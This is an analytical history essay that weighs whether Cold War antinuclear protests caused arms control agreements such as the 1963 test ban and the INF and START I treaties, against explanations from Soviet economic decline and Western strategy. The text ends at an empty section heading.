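# Did antinuclear publics change Cold War arms control?

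## Protests, treaties and the question of cause

Between 1954 and 1987, millions of people in Europe, North America, Japan and the Pacific demonstrated against nuclear weapons. In the same years, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements limiting those weapons. Historians disagree about whether the protests helped bring about the agreements. Some argue that public pressure pushed reluctant governments into restraint, while others think the agreements resulted from military strategy and the cost of the arms race. Many scholars of social movements take a third view, that protest mattered only when people in power had their own reasons to take up the protesters' demands.

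The dispute is mainly about arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons or their testing. Many of the marchers wanted disarmament instead, which means getting rid of the weapons. The term "antinuclear public" covers both the organised protesters and the wider population whose fear of nuclear weapons officials could see in polls, votes and letters.

### Two waves of protest

The historian Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb*, dates the worldwide movement from the atmospheric nuclear tests of 1954. Such tests produce radioactive fallout, which often lands far from the site. In March that year an American test in the Pacific irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Japanese women started a petition against the bomb, which 32 million people eventually signed, according to *The Power of Protest*. A national organisation, Gensuikyo, formed to continue the campaign.

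In the United States, opposition to nuclear weapons gained momentum in 1957. That year, according to the NYC Nuclear Archive, the humanitarian Albert Schweitzer condemned atomic bombs in a speech, a congressional subcommittee held hearings on fallout, and 2,000 scientists petitioned for an international agreement to end testing. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) grew out of this mood. Some of its women members later left for a looser network, Women Strike for Peace, because they found SANE's male leaders slow to act. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, the network charged no dues and kept no member information so that anticommunist investigators in Congress would have nothing to collect. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. At their height, these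 drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Wittner's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013).

The movement shrank after 1963. Wittner attributes this to exhaustion, the pull of the campaign against the Vietnam War, and the 1963 test ban treaty, which led many people to believe the danger had passed.

Protest revived in the late 1970s and became far larger after 1980. One cause was a new generation of missiles in or aimed at Europe, the Soviet SS-20s and the American Pershing II and cruise missiles, which newspapers called Euromissiles. Another was loose talk of nuclear war in Ronald Reagan's new administration. CND became active again, and church groups in the Netherlands and West Germany, the new West German Green Party and a network called European Nuclear Disarmament organised against the missiles. The American Nuclear Freeze campaign asked for the United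 States and the Soviet Union both to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That autumn majorities backed the Freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and in the autumn of 1983 some five million people demonstrated around the world.

These figures come from a talk Wittner gave to a Canadian disarmament network. He is both the movement's main historian and an advocate for it. Any total for one season across dozens of countries can only be rough, but nobody disputes that the crowds were very large.

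### The agreements

A nuclear weapon consists of a warhead, which explodes, and a carrier such as a missile or a bomber. Negotiators have mostly limited the carriers. In the talks that ended in May 1972, Soviet negotiators wanted to discuss only anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive weapons as well. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks SALT I SALT II* describes the compromise, a treaty on ABMs and an interim agreement on offensive arms. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers at levels given in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

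Arms control can include limits on defences to preserve deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. A country that could stop the retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

Three of the documents in the table bound both superpowers to limits, counting the pair signed in 1972 as one. In one of the other two, NATO (1979), the Western military alliance, announced its own plan to deploy new missiles along with an offer of talks. The other, the 1985 joint statement reproduced by the Reagan Library (1985), limited no weapons.

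A treaty usually takes effect only after ratification, the formal step by which a state accepts it as binding. In the United States, the president needs the Senate's consent to ratify. The test ban moved quickly: the three governments signed it on 5 August 1963, the Senate consented on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) took almost six months, from December 1987 to June 1988, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). SALT II, the follow-up to the 1972 agreements, never took effect, though Wittner notes that the Reagan administration kept to its limits for years.

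| Date | Document | Main terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty (US, UK, USSR) | Bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water; leaves underground tests legal | National Archives |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I interim agreement and ABM Treaty (US, USSR) | Freezes land-based long-range missile silos at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet; caps submarine launch tubes; limits ABM systems | NTI, Arms Control Association |
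| 12 December 1979 | Dual-track decision (NATO) | Plans 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Europe; offers the USSR talks on limiting such missiles | NATO |
| 21 November 1985 | Geneva joint statement (Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev) | Agrees that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" | Reagan Library |
| 8 December 1987 | INF Treaty (US, USSR) | Eliminates ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: 846 American, 1,846 Soviet | State Department |

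The INF Treaty was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles, but Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, put the 2,692 missiles at only 3 to 4 per cent of existing nuclear arsenals. They also point out that each side could remove and keep the warheads before scrapping the missiles.

### Why sequence does not prove cause

The dates suggest that protest may have influenced arms control, since one wave ended in a test ban and the next was followed by the removal of the missiles that had prompted it. The 1972 agreements fit this pattern badly, because the disarmament organisations had dwindled by then. The sociologist Meyer partly accounts for this in *How to Save the World*, noting that a campaign against ABM systems did precede the treaty that limited them. That campaign was much narrower than the waves before and after it, so anyone who credits it with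 the treaty has to explain why so little protest was enough, and the treaty may not have needed any.

Even when an agreement closely follows protest, more than one explanation is possible. Protest may have produced the agreement, or a crisis may have produced both. In October 1962 the superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to the bomb, describes how the crisis sharpened public fears that were already strong. The crisis also frightened the leaders. If that fear was what led them to sign a test ban ten months later, they would have signed it even without the marches.

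Finally, leaders may have used protest as an excuse. A president who wants a treaty to save money can tell his generals that voters leave him no choice. His speeches and memoranda will then cite public opinion repeatedly, although it was not why he wanted the treaty. Public opinion may still have helped him win the argument with the generals, which is a real but smaller effect. Governments can also offer negotiations mainly to quieten protests. Meyer argues that political leaders have often used arms control to manage opposition at home as well as the arms race. In such cases protest causes the offer, but other factors determine whether an agreement follows.

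Policy also affects protest. According to Meyer, movements against nuclear weapons grow when governments raise military spending or abandon arms control and when experts disagree with one another, and they decline once the authorities seem to have the problem under control. If an agreement causes protest to decline, it will come just after the protest's peak whether or not protest helped produce it, so the timing alone cannot show that it did.

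To say that protest caused the 1963 test ban is to claim that, without protest, the treaty would have come later, in a different form or not at all. If the same three governments would have signed the same text in 1966 without any marches, protest brought the treaty forward by three years and reduced fallout during that time. If they would have signed a weaker text, or none, protest strengthened the treaty or made it possible. Each of these claims needs different evidence. Some effects are even harder to see because, as Meyer observes, preventing something worse can be a victory, and it leaves the record looking as if nothing happened.

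### Six levels of outcome

Much of the disagreement comes from historians measuring different things. One may find that demonstrations worried a cabinet minister, another that the missiles arrived on schedule, and both can be right. It helps to ask how far the protests' influence reached.

| Level | What it means | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials follow the movement and worry about it | Minutes, memoranda and commissioned polls from the time |
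| Agenda | A government takes the subject up for decision or negotiation | The subject enters official papers after protest rises, with no new military reason for it |
| Proposal | A government offers specific terms | Drafts that change after demonstrations or elections, with notes giving the reason |
| Agreement | Governments sign and ratify | A date brought forward, a concession made, or legislators' votes won, where papers tie the change to public opinion |
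| Weapons | The number, type or location of weapons, or the testing of them, changes | Totals set against earlier plans and against countries or years with little protest |
| Use | Leaders refrain from using the weapons in war | Records of crises in which officials considered use and gave the public reaction as a reason against it |

The test ban is the simplest example of success on one level and failure on the next. The campaign had officials' attention by 1957, when President Eisenhower told government scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Governments put a test ban on the agenda of international talks, made proposals, and signed an agreement in 1963. The signatories never again exploded a nuclear weapon in the open air, and fallout dropped sharply, as the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records. The treaty gave campaigners most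 of what they wanted on clean air, but it did very little to stop the arms race. Although its preamble had looked forward to ending all test explosions "for all time", Meyer notes that the number of nuclear tests went up after 1963 because testing moved underground.

Influence doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. Reagan's administration wanted 200 MX missiles, a new long-range type, but Congress eventually funded 50. Wittner attributes much of this cut to Democrats who were courting disarmament groups, and no treaty was involved. A movement can also fail at the top level and still have an effect at lower ones. Meyer warns against judging a movement by its largest demand, since every big coalition contains people who want far more than it could ever get.

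Historians have five main kinds of evidence for placing an influence on these levels, and each has a weakness.

The best of these sources are documents written before a decision, because nobody had yet had time to tidy up the story. Eisenhower's remark is good evidence that protest had his attention, but weaker evidence about what he did, since American testing went on until a voluntary halt began in 1958. Meyer thinks memoirs prove little, because officials prefer to claim the credit themselves, and he would rather look for policy changes that are difficult to explain without protest. But if officials rarely credit protesters, the few who do deserve closer attention. Wittner quotes McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, agreeing that the test ban "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Bundy wrote that years afterwards, however, and "world opinion" includes allied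 governments and a dozen resolutions of the UN General Assembly as well as protesters.

Timing can help identify the cause of a treaty in a way that a long list of demonstrations cannot. Talks on a test ban began in May 1955 and lasted eight years. A movement that was active for most of that period does not by itself explain why the governments signed in 1963 and not in 1959. The explanation must include something that changed, such as a surge in protest, a shift in relations between the superpowers or a new leader.

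A change in a treaty's content is stronger evidence for an explanation when no other explanation predicts it. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that spread fallout and allowed underground tests, which mostly did not. That is what we would expect if governments were answering public fear, but also if they simply banned what they could check, because disagreements over verification kept underground tests out of the ban. The treaty's scope is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

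The remaining approach is to compare places with little or no protest to those with more. The Soviet government harassed and imprisoned independent peace activists, so domestic protest can hardly explain the treaties it signed, although protest in the West may have reached its leaders by other routes. The five countries chosen to host the American missiles (Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands) allow a closer comparison, since they faced the same NATO decision with movements of different strength. Such comparisons are difficult because protest tends to appear where policy is most alarming and politicians are already divided, and a divided government may change course even without protest.

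## The view that protest restrained governments

Lawrence Wittner makes the fullest case that protest did cause restraint. His trilogy, *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003), follows the movement from the 1940s to the start of the 21st century. In a talk at the Wilson Center, summarized in the center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he argued that public opinion was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit, reduce or give up nuclear weapons, and that the disarmament movement drove that opinion. He compares leaving the movement out of this history to explaining American civil rights laws without the civil rights movement.

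The comparison with the civil rights movement is imperfect because its marchers pressed the same Congress that passed the laws, while a treaty between the superpowers also needed the signature of Soviet leaders, who jailed protesters. Wittner answers that Mikhail Gorbachev sought out Western campaigners. Peace Magazine's review of *Toward Nuclear Abolition* calls Wittner's causal argument "air-tight" but points out that the campaigners Gorbachev respected were foreigners.

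According to Bone, in *Peace through Protest?*, Wittner thought the movement's campaigns had been "ineffectual", since the bomb was still there, until he read the government records. In the autumn of 1961 he had joined a demonstration outside the White House against new nuclear tests, which he assumed was pointless. Years later, as a review of his memoir in New Politics recounts, he found an oral history by Adrian Fisher, who had been deputy director of Kennedy's arms control agency. Fisher recalled that public pressure, including the pickets, had made the administration put off resuming atmospheric tests until the following April. The tests still took place. Much of Wittner's evidence likewise consists of documents or recollections that link a delay or softening of policy to public pressure.

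His argument begins with an assumption about how governments behave when nobody presses them. He thinks that states with no higher authority over them look for safety in stronger weapons, so that restraint is the thing to explain. In *The Power of Protest* he lists presidents who fit the assumption. Eisenhower wanted to use nuclear weapons "exactly as you would use a bullet", Kennedy campaigned on a nuclear build-up, and Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms treaty that his predecessors signed. All of them later accepted limits. Wittner's case that protest brought them round rests on four claims:

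1. Governments showed most restraint when protest was at its height.
2. Officials' private records show that they followed the movement closely and feared it.
3. Their policies then moved towards what the movement wanted.
4. Former officials say that public pressure was one of their reasons.

The assumption needs testing as much as the claims do, because presidents can change their minds after a crisis, a briefing or a look at the budget. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Toward Nuclear Abolition* reports that James Goodby, a retired ambassador, objected that Wittner too often treats presidents as having no settled opinions. Goodby thought that Reagan had opposed the earlier treaties because they did not go far enough. If so, Reagan changed his mind much less than Wittner's list suggests.

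### How Cortright, Maar and Freeman differ from Wittner

David Cortright, a leader of SANE in the 1980s, makes a narrower claim in *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty*, published in The Nation. He argues that protest affected both the timing of the Reagan administration's talks on missiles in Europe and what it proposed there. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had told Catholic bishops that the administration would not negotiate seriously until the United States had rearmed, which he expected to take eight years. But the talks opened in the autumn of 1981, in Reagan's first year. Cortright also says that American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse their opening offer. Protest may therefore have brought the talks forward by years without making the American side any keener to reach an agreement.

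In *Freeze!*, a history of the American campaign, Maar (2022) argues that the movement helped create the conditions in which the Cold War ended. In a 2022 commentary on the book, Maar also credits Reagan and Gorbachev, but says that activism and public opinion had transformed the way the superpowers talked to each other. Maar's claim is weaker than Wittner's because it makes protest one of several necessary causes.

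Maar also thinks Reagan's landslide re-election in 1984 did "irreparable damage" to the Freeze campaign. Cortright (2022), reviewing the book in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, calls this overstated, because SANE's membership kept rising and lobbyists kept winning votes in Congress. The disagreement affects how we explain the INF Treaty, signed three years later. If Maar is right, much of the American pressure had gone by then, and protest could have influenced the treaty mainly through promises leaders had already made. On Cortright's account, Reagan still faced an active movement when he signed.

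Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* (2023) departs furthest from Wittner. She counts Reagan and Gorbachev as nuclear abolitionists alongside the marchers, because they too wanted a world without nuclear weapons. She argues that together they moved the superpowers from limiting the growth of their arsenals to reducing them. In *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman*, an interview with Johnson (2024), she says that activists need allies in government to influence policy, and that earlier waves of the movement had less influence partly because they lacked such allies.

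Wittner and Freeman therefore disagree about how protest affected Reagan. Wittner grants that Reagan was more open to disarmament than many people realised, but argues that he made it a priority because of public pressure. In Freeman's account, the movement dismayed Reagan because he shared its aim but thought its strategy would endanger the country, so he wanted to show that his own strategy worked better. She reports that he met the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott at the White House in December 1982 and later referred to her in National Security Council meetings. Freeman's account implies that the protests would have achieved less under a president who did not want to abolish nuclear weapons.

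### Do the peaks of protest match restraint?

Wittner adds a wave of protest in the 1940s to the two that followed the Pacific tests of 1954 and the missile decisions of the late 1970s. He credits the 1940s wave with President Truman's decision to explore the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. He credits the second wave with the 1958 halt in testing and the 1963 treaty, and the third with the arms reductions of the Reagan years.

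Protest and arms control matched less closely than this suggests. The Baruch Plan never became an agreement, and Truman went on to order hydrogen bombs. The 1972 agreements came between two waves of protest, and the largest cuts came after the third wave had passed. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, writes that the campaign "dropped out of sight in the late 1980s", yet the superpowers signed the START I treaty on long-range weapons in 1991, and both withdrew other weapons without a treaty. The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from around 70,000 at its peak to under 15,000 when Wittner spoke to Waging Nonviolence, and much of that fall took place after the protests had subsided.

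Wittner replies that governments still feared that mass protests would return. In 1989 the American and British governments wanted to improve their short-range nuclear weapons in Western Europe, and several allies resisted. James Baker, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that NATO would not survive another crisis over deploying nuclear weapons. His account is good evidence for this one decision. Applied generally, though, the reply makes the claim about peaks almost impossible to refute, because restraint during a wave of protest would show pressure and restraint afterward would show fear of the next wave. The reply therefore works only where there is a record of that fear, as there is in Baker's case.

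Wittner also argues that restraint weakens when protest fades. He points to the years after the Cold War, when India and Pakistan became nuclear powers, the US Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear tests, and George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed by then, which left the United States with less reason to bargain.

A deeper problem is that international tension can cause both protest and negotiation, as the Cuban crisis may have done. Wittner himself attributes the second wave of protest to hydrogen bomb tests and the third to the collapse of détente, the easing of superpower relations in the 1970s. Evangelista (2026), in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, describes a new peace movement forming before Reagan's election, amid the NATO missile decision, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a leaked American directive on limited nuclear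 war. Citizens march at once after events like these, while leaders begin talks that take years to finish, so a treaty would follow the marches even if they had no effect on it.

One way to separate the effects of protest and tension is to look for a period of tension without protest. The early 1950s come closest. According to Wittner, the first wave of protest had collapsed because the Cold War made disarmament look hopeless and because people feared being labelled subversives. The superpowers were on opposite sides of the Korean War, and they agreed no limits on nuclear weapons. Tension alone therefore did not produce arms control, but this supports Wittner's case only weakly, because the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in 1949 and had strong reason to catch up before accepting limits.

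### From official worry to changed policy

The evidence that officials worried about antinuclear opinion is strong. In March 1958 Eisenhower said privately that world opinion had more power than the new weapons to make the United States follow certain policies. Maar found internal memos in which Reagan's advisers, including his national security adviser William Clark, worried about the "accelerating growth of anti-nuclear sentiment". Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator, disputed parts of Wittner's thesis at the Wilson Center but agreed that he and his colleagues had responded to the movement every day.

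It is less clear what officials did in response. Riveles described a contest in which officials and activists both tried to win over the public, and he thought officials had more freedom of action than Wittner allows. The Reagan White House, for example, organised a large speaking campaign against the Freeze. Officials alarmed by protest could change their speeches without changing their missile deployments.

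One of Wittner's two replies is that public relations can constrain a government. In a Boston Review essay, he quotes a July 1982 letter from the conservative campaigner Terry Dolan, who complained that the White House's new peaceful language was shifting the debate onto its opponents' terms. A government that makes a popular offer expecting a refusal also has trouble withdrawing it if the other side accepts. This mechanism is real, but it requires a Soviet leader willing to accept, and Western protest does not by itself produce one.

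Wittner's other reply is that the movement worked through people who controlled things the president needed. Congress could refuse money for new weapons, and European allies could refuse to host them. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from 1983, told Wittner that the administration needed political support to get its appropriations, which required an arms control policy "worthy of the name". This is the best part of the argument, because it shows how a president who did not care what protesters thought might still have had to change policy. It is also compatible with Congress and the allies having had their own reasons, such as cost.

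Critics also doubt that policy moved towards the movement's demands. Griffith (2025), reviewing Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, argues that it exaggerates the influence of grassroots activists. Instead of accepting a freeze, Reagan deployed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe and then traded them for the removal of the Soviet ones. Griffith adds that the administration had a strategic reason to sign the treaty, since the Soviet missiles threatened Western forces and bases and inspectors could check that they had gone.

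Wittner concedes that the superpowers never negotiated a freeze. He still counts the freeze campaign as a success, because by the early 1990s both had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. But the Cold War was over by then, which could explain the halt without the campaign. The European movement supports his view better, because many of its members demanded that both sides remove their missiles, which is close to what the 1987 treaty did.

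### How far to trust the witnesses

Wittner also relies on what officials said afterwards. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave SANE and Women Strike for Peace the main credit for the test ban, and Wittner interviewed many of Reagan's officials himself. Such sources lean towards his conclusion, because activists' papers record what activists did, and a former official who meets a historian of the peace movement will naturally talk about that movement. Wittner was also a co-chair of the board of Peace Action, which SANE and the Freeze campaign merged to form.

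In his defence, Wittner began his archival research as a sceptic, and some of his best witnesses were the movement's enemies. Dolan had no wish to flatter protesters, but he had a motive to exaggerate their success because he wanted to shame the White House into a harder line. Freeman provides a partial check because she relied mostly on archives rather than interviews, and she too found Reagan and Gorbachev referring to activists.

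None of this compares the public's influence with other influences. A researcher who searches government files for mentions of protest will find them, but must also weigh the discussions in which nobody mentioned it before calling protest the critical factor. David Patterson, a former chief editor of the State Department's published diplomatic records, concluded that most top leaders were fairly pragmatic about nuclear policy and that the movement was only one of several important factors. Wittner's general evidence supports that judgement better than his own.

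Public opinion can also discourage restraint. The *New Politics* reviewer admires Wittner but thinks he makes Kennedy look too conciliatory in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy offered to remove American missiles from Turkey only if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, kept the offer secret. He would have had less reason to hide this concession if he had thought the public simply wanted peace.

### What the view predicts

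If protest was the critical factor, the records of particular decisions should show its influence. The table lists what we should expect in the main cases if Wittner is right, and what would count against his view.

| Case | Expected if protest was critical | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | Leaders give public fear of fallout as a reason for a concession or for signing that year | Leaders move because of the Cuban crisis and worry about the public mainly when they need Senate votes |
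| Missiles in Europe, 1977–1983 | NATO's offers change after demonstrations, and host countries with stronger movements delay or refuse | NATO settles its offers in advance, and missiles arrive on schedule whatever the size of the protests |
| American campaigns of the 1980s | Congress cuts the weapons that campaigners targeted, and members cite their voters | Congress cuts weapons that were already too costly or hard to base |
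| 1985 joint statement | The wording grows out of attempts to answer protesters | The wording comes from the leaders' own convictions or from diplomatic need |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Gorbachev changes his terms because of public opinion abroad, and Reagan cannot afford to refuse | Soviet leaders act on military danger and cost, and mention opinion only as a bonus |
| Non-use since 1945 | Officials reject nuclear weapons because of the likely public reaction, even where they do not fear retaliation | Officials reject them because they lack suitable targets or fear a wider war |

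If Freeman is right that activists need leaders who share their aim, the protests of 1981 to 1983 should have changed American policy much more than Soviet policy, and Soviet policy should have shifted only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

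## The view that strategy and economics decided

Realists explain what states do by their military power, security interests and resources, and they give public opinion little weight. On their account of the Cold War, governments signed arms agreements that made them safer or saved them money, and would have done so without public protest. Realists have made this case with two arguments that are easy to confuse. The decline argument is that the Soviet economy could no longer sustain the arms race, whatever the West did. The peace-through-strength argument is that the Western build-up made Soviet leaders accept reductions. These conflict, because the first implies that Soviet leaders would have had to retreat even without Reagan's new weapons, while the second implies that economic decline alone had left them a choice.

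Both arguments are mainly about the 1980s. Realists who write about the 1963 test ban tend to stress the question of whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons. Soviet decline does not explain that treaty well, since Khrushchev had boasted only two years earlier that his country would overtake the United States. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, President Johnson sent a delegation to tell Western European governments that the agency put Soviet growth in 1963 at only 2.5 per cent, but the treaty was already in force by then.

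### An economy that stopped catching up

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) makes the fullest case for the decline argument. Apart from the war years, they write, the Soviet economy grew fast from the 1920s to the 1960s. Growth slowed steadily after 1960 and worsened suddenly in the mid-1970s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* gives averages of 4 per cent a year from 1969 to 1975 and 2 per cent from 1975 to 1985. *The Soviet Economy in 1988* gives an American estimate of about 1.5 per cent three years into Gorbachev's rule.

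Economists disagree about the exact rates of Soviet growth. Official statistics exaggerated output, and critics thought the CIA's reworked figures were still too high. The Russian economist G. I. Khanin tried to remove the contradictions in both sets of figures and arrived at lower ones. But all three sets show the slowdown, and all three count some goods that were too poorly made to use. Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, disputes only the date, because Soviet leaders and American specialists had both seen the problem by the late 1960s.

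Two per cent growth is not catastrophic, so Brooks and Wohlforth explain why it mattered so much by comparing the Soviet Union with Britain before 1914. Britain grew about 0.8 points a year more slowly than Germany and reorganised its foreign policy in response. In the decade before 1985 the Soviet Union grew a full point a year more slowly than the United States. It was also worse placed than Britain had been, because it had one rival to measure itself against and most of the other large economies were that rival's allies. Soviet output peaked relative to American output in 1970, at 57 per cent, on a CIA estimate that many economists think too high. The Soviet Union was so far behind that it could sustain its challenge only while it was catching up.

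The Soviet Union was also subsidising its allies in Eastern Europe and falling behind in electronics. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million. Soviet officers feared the next generation of American conventional weapons, which would depend on microelectronics.

Brooks and Wohlforth use these pressures to explain a change in ideas as well as in budgets. Many scholars credit the end of the Cold War to the "new thinking" of Gorbachev and his advisers, some of whom had contacts with Western campaigners. If decline produced the new thinking, the campaigners influenced its wording more than its direction. Brooks and Wohlforth test this by looking at Soviet hardliners, who felt the economic pressure but resisted the new ideas. Gorbachev's chief of staff Valery Boldin, who later joined the coup against him, also acknowledged that the United States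 had entered a "real technological revolution". English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth favour material causes and leave out the new thinkers. The hardliners' views are good evidence of whether Soviet leaders saw the problem, but weaker evidence of whether all of them would have chosen Gorbachev's solution.

### How much the Soviet Union spent on defence

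The strain depended on how much of the country's output went to the armed forces, and estimates differ widely. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet defence minister was still claiming 3 per cent in March 1989, and Gorbachev admitted to 9 per cent that May. American intelligence thought both figures far too low. An earlier CIA report, covering costs up to 1983, had put the share at about 14 per cent.

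| Who made the estimate | Period | Defence as share of Soviet output |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitri Yazov, Soviet defence minister | 1989 | 3% |
| Gorbachev | 1989 | 9% |
| CIA | About 1983 | 14% |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 1989 | 15–17% |
| Brooks and Wohlforth, from several sources | Early 1980s | 15–20% |

Secrecy explains part of the range, and the Soviet minister's figure was a fiction. But honest analysts could not agree either. In a market economy, the price of a tank gives some idea of what else the same resources could have produced. Soviet officials set prices by decree, so a calculation in roubles depended on their decisions. Pricing Soviet forces in dollars instead meant estimating what they would have cost in America, and the CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* calls that an even worse measure of the burden. At one time the agency's figures produced a puzzle, which it discussed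 in *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*: the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one and supported forces at least as large, yet apparently devoted about the same share of output to them.

The size of the Soviet economy was also in dispute. Trachtenberg quotes a complaint from 1990 that Americans had "hugely overestimated" it for forty years. If the complaint was right, the same army took up a larger share of the economy than Americans had thought.

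Brooks and Wohlforth put the Soviet burden at four or more times the American one, but the CIA report put it at double, 14 per cent against 7 per cent. They also show the share rising in the early 1980s, while the CIA thought it had been roughly constant since 1965. The difference in trend matters to their argument because a constant burden cannot by itself explain why policy changed in the 1980s, though it would have hurt more as growth slowed.

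A treaty would not have released the money automatically either. *Many Burdens of Defense* warned that moving research and development out of the defence sector would require drastic administrative reform.

### Peace through strength

In 1992 President George Bush gave the popular version of the other argument when he said, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." Wittner quotes the remark in Boston Review to refute it, and names the historian John Lewis Gaddis as a scholar who takes a similar line. Gaddis's position is more careful than Bush's. Leffler (2018) groups him with Hal Brands and William Inboden, who find a deliberate strategy in two presidential directives of 1982 and 1983. The directives called for building up American strength, containing Soviet expansion, encouraging change inside the Soviet bloc, and negotiating. On this view, Reagan was preparing to bargain while he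 rearmed.

George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state from 1982, worked on the same principle. The historian Stephan Kieninger writes that Shultz believed a treaty on missiles in Europe had to begin with a build-up, because the Soviet Union would not give up missiles that NATO could not match. Shultz saw the arrival of the first American missiles in November 1983 as a turning point in the Cold War. But Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks that winter, and new talks began only in March 1985. If the deployment led to the eventual treaty, it did so after a long delay, during which the Soviet leader changed.

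Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, thinks Reagan's military build-up produced concessions by changing Soviet beliefs. Soviet strategists judged the world by the "correlation of forces", their assessment of which side military, economic and political trends favoured, and in the 1970s they thought the trends favoured them. American rearmament helped to discredit that view and so made room for other ideas when Gorbachev arrived. Knopf rejects the simplest explanation, that the Soviet Union bankrupted itself trying to keep up, because Soviet military spending never rose to match Reagan's. His mechanism is more plausible than bankruptcy but also weaker, since Soviet leaders who had lost their confidence could still have responded in several ways.

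American strength was also less secure than Bush's remark suggests. Knopf notes that a majority of Americans wanted higher defence spending before Reagan took office, but from 1983 more people wanted to cut it than to raise it. According to Leffler, Gorbachev doubted in 1985 that the build-up would last. Wittner cites Shultz and Frank Carlucci, later defence secretary, on the MX, a land-based missile that Congress had cut heavily. Both said that difficulty in deploying land-based missiles made the administration keener on START, the talks on long-range weapons. In that case American weakness, caused partly by the antinuclear public, pushed the United States towards an agreement.

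### Arms control as a way to compete

Arms control may not always be a form of restraint. *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability in START to tip the nuclear balance in its own favour. In 1961 the theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described a situation as stable when neither side would gain by starting a war, because each could survive an attack and retaliate. By their standard, accurate missiles that can destroy the other side's weapons are dangerous whoever owns them, and so are the missile defences that the ABM Treaty limited.

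The Reagan administration applied the standard selectively. It called the big Soviet land-based missiles destabilising, but presented American submarine missiles, bombers and cruise missiles as stabilising because they could survive an attack. It said little about their growing ability to carry one out. Around 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union kept 75 per cent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles and the United States 24 per cent. Equal limits on such missiles would therefore force the Soviet Union to rebuild its arsenal but barely affect the American one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

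Over six years the Soviet Union gave up most of its opening position.

| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | START I treaty, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | No new limits | New limits as a condition of any cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Larger cuts than for other weapons | No special cuts | Soviet SS-18s halved, from 308 to 154 |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban on ranges over 600 km | Unverified pledge of at most 880 nuclear ones each |
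| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allowed | Ban on ranges over 600 km | Allowed, with generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Banned | Allowed | Allowed, with limits on movement |

Under the treaty's counting rules, a B-52 bomber that could carry 20 cruise missiles counted as only 10 warheads. The nominal limit was 6,000 warheads on each side, but an internal Soviet analysis calculated that the United States could deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Mobile missiles were stabilising in theory because they were hard to hit, but American officials privately objected to them because the United States could not target them.

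Antinuclear protest played a part in the administration's turn to stability. Reagan did not mention stability when he proposed START in November 1981. The language of stability became prominent the next spring, when his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, urged a dramatic offer to "reverse the momentum of the peace movement". In 1983 a presidential commission used the same language to defend the MX, and Congress agreed to fund a reduced number. Protest had influenced the government's proposal, but the administration then used that proposal to win money for weapons the protesters opposed. An agreement that follows protest therefore does not always bring the restraint protesters wanted.

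START I served American strategy, but it also cut both arsenals, and the article may make it look more lopsided than it was. Measuring a treaty against opening positions exaggerates the losses of the side that started with more demands it was willing to drop. Some experts in the Soviet foreign ministry also wanted to rely less on fixed missiles, which they thought were too easy to destroy. And the United States withdrew its nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles from everyday service two months after signing, although the treaty did not require it.

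### What decline does not explain

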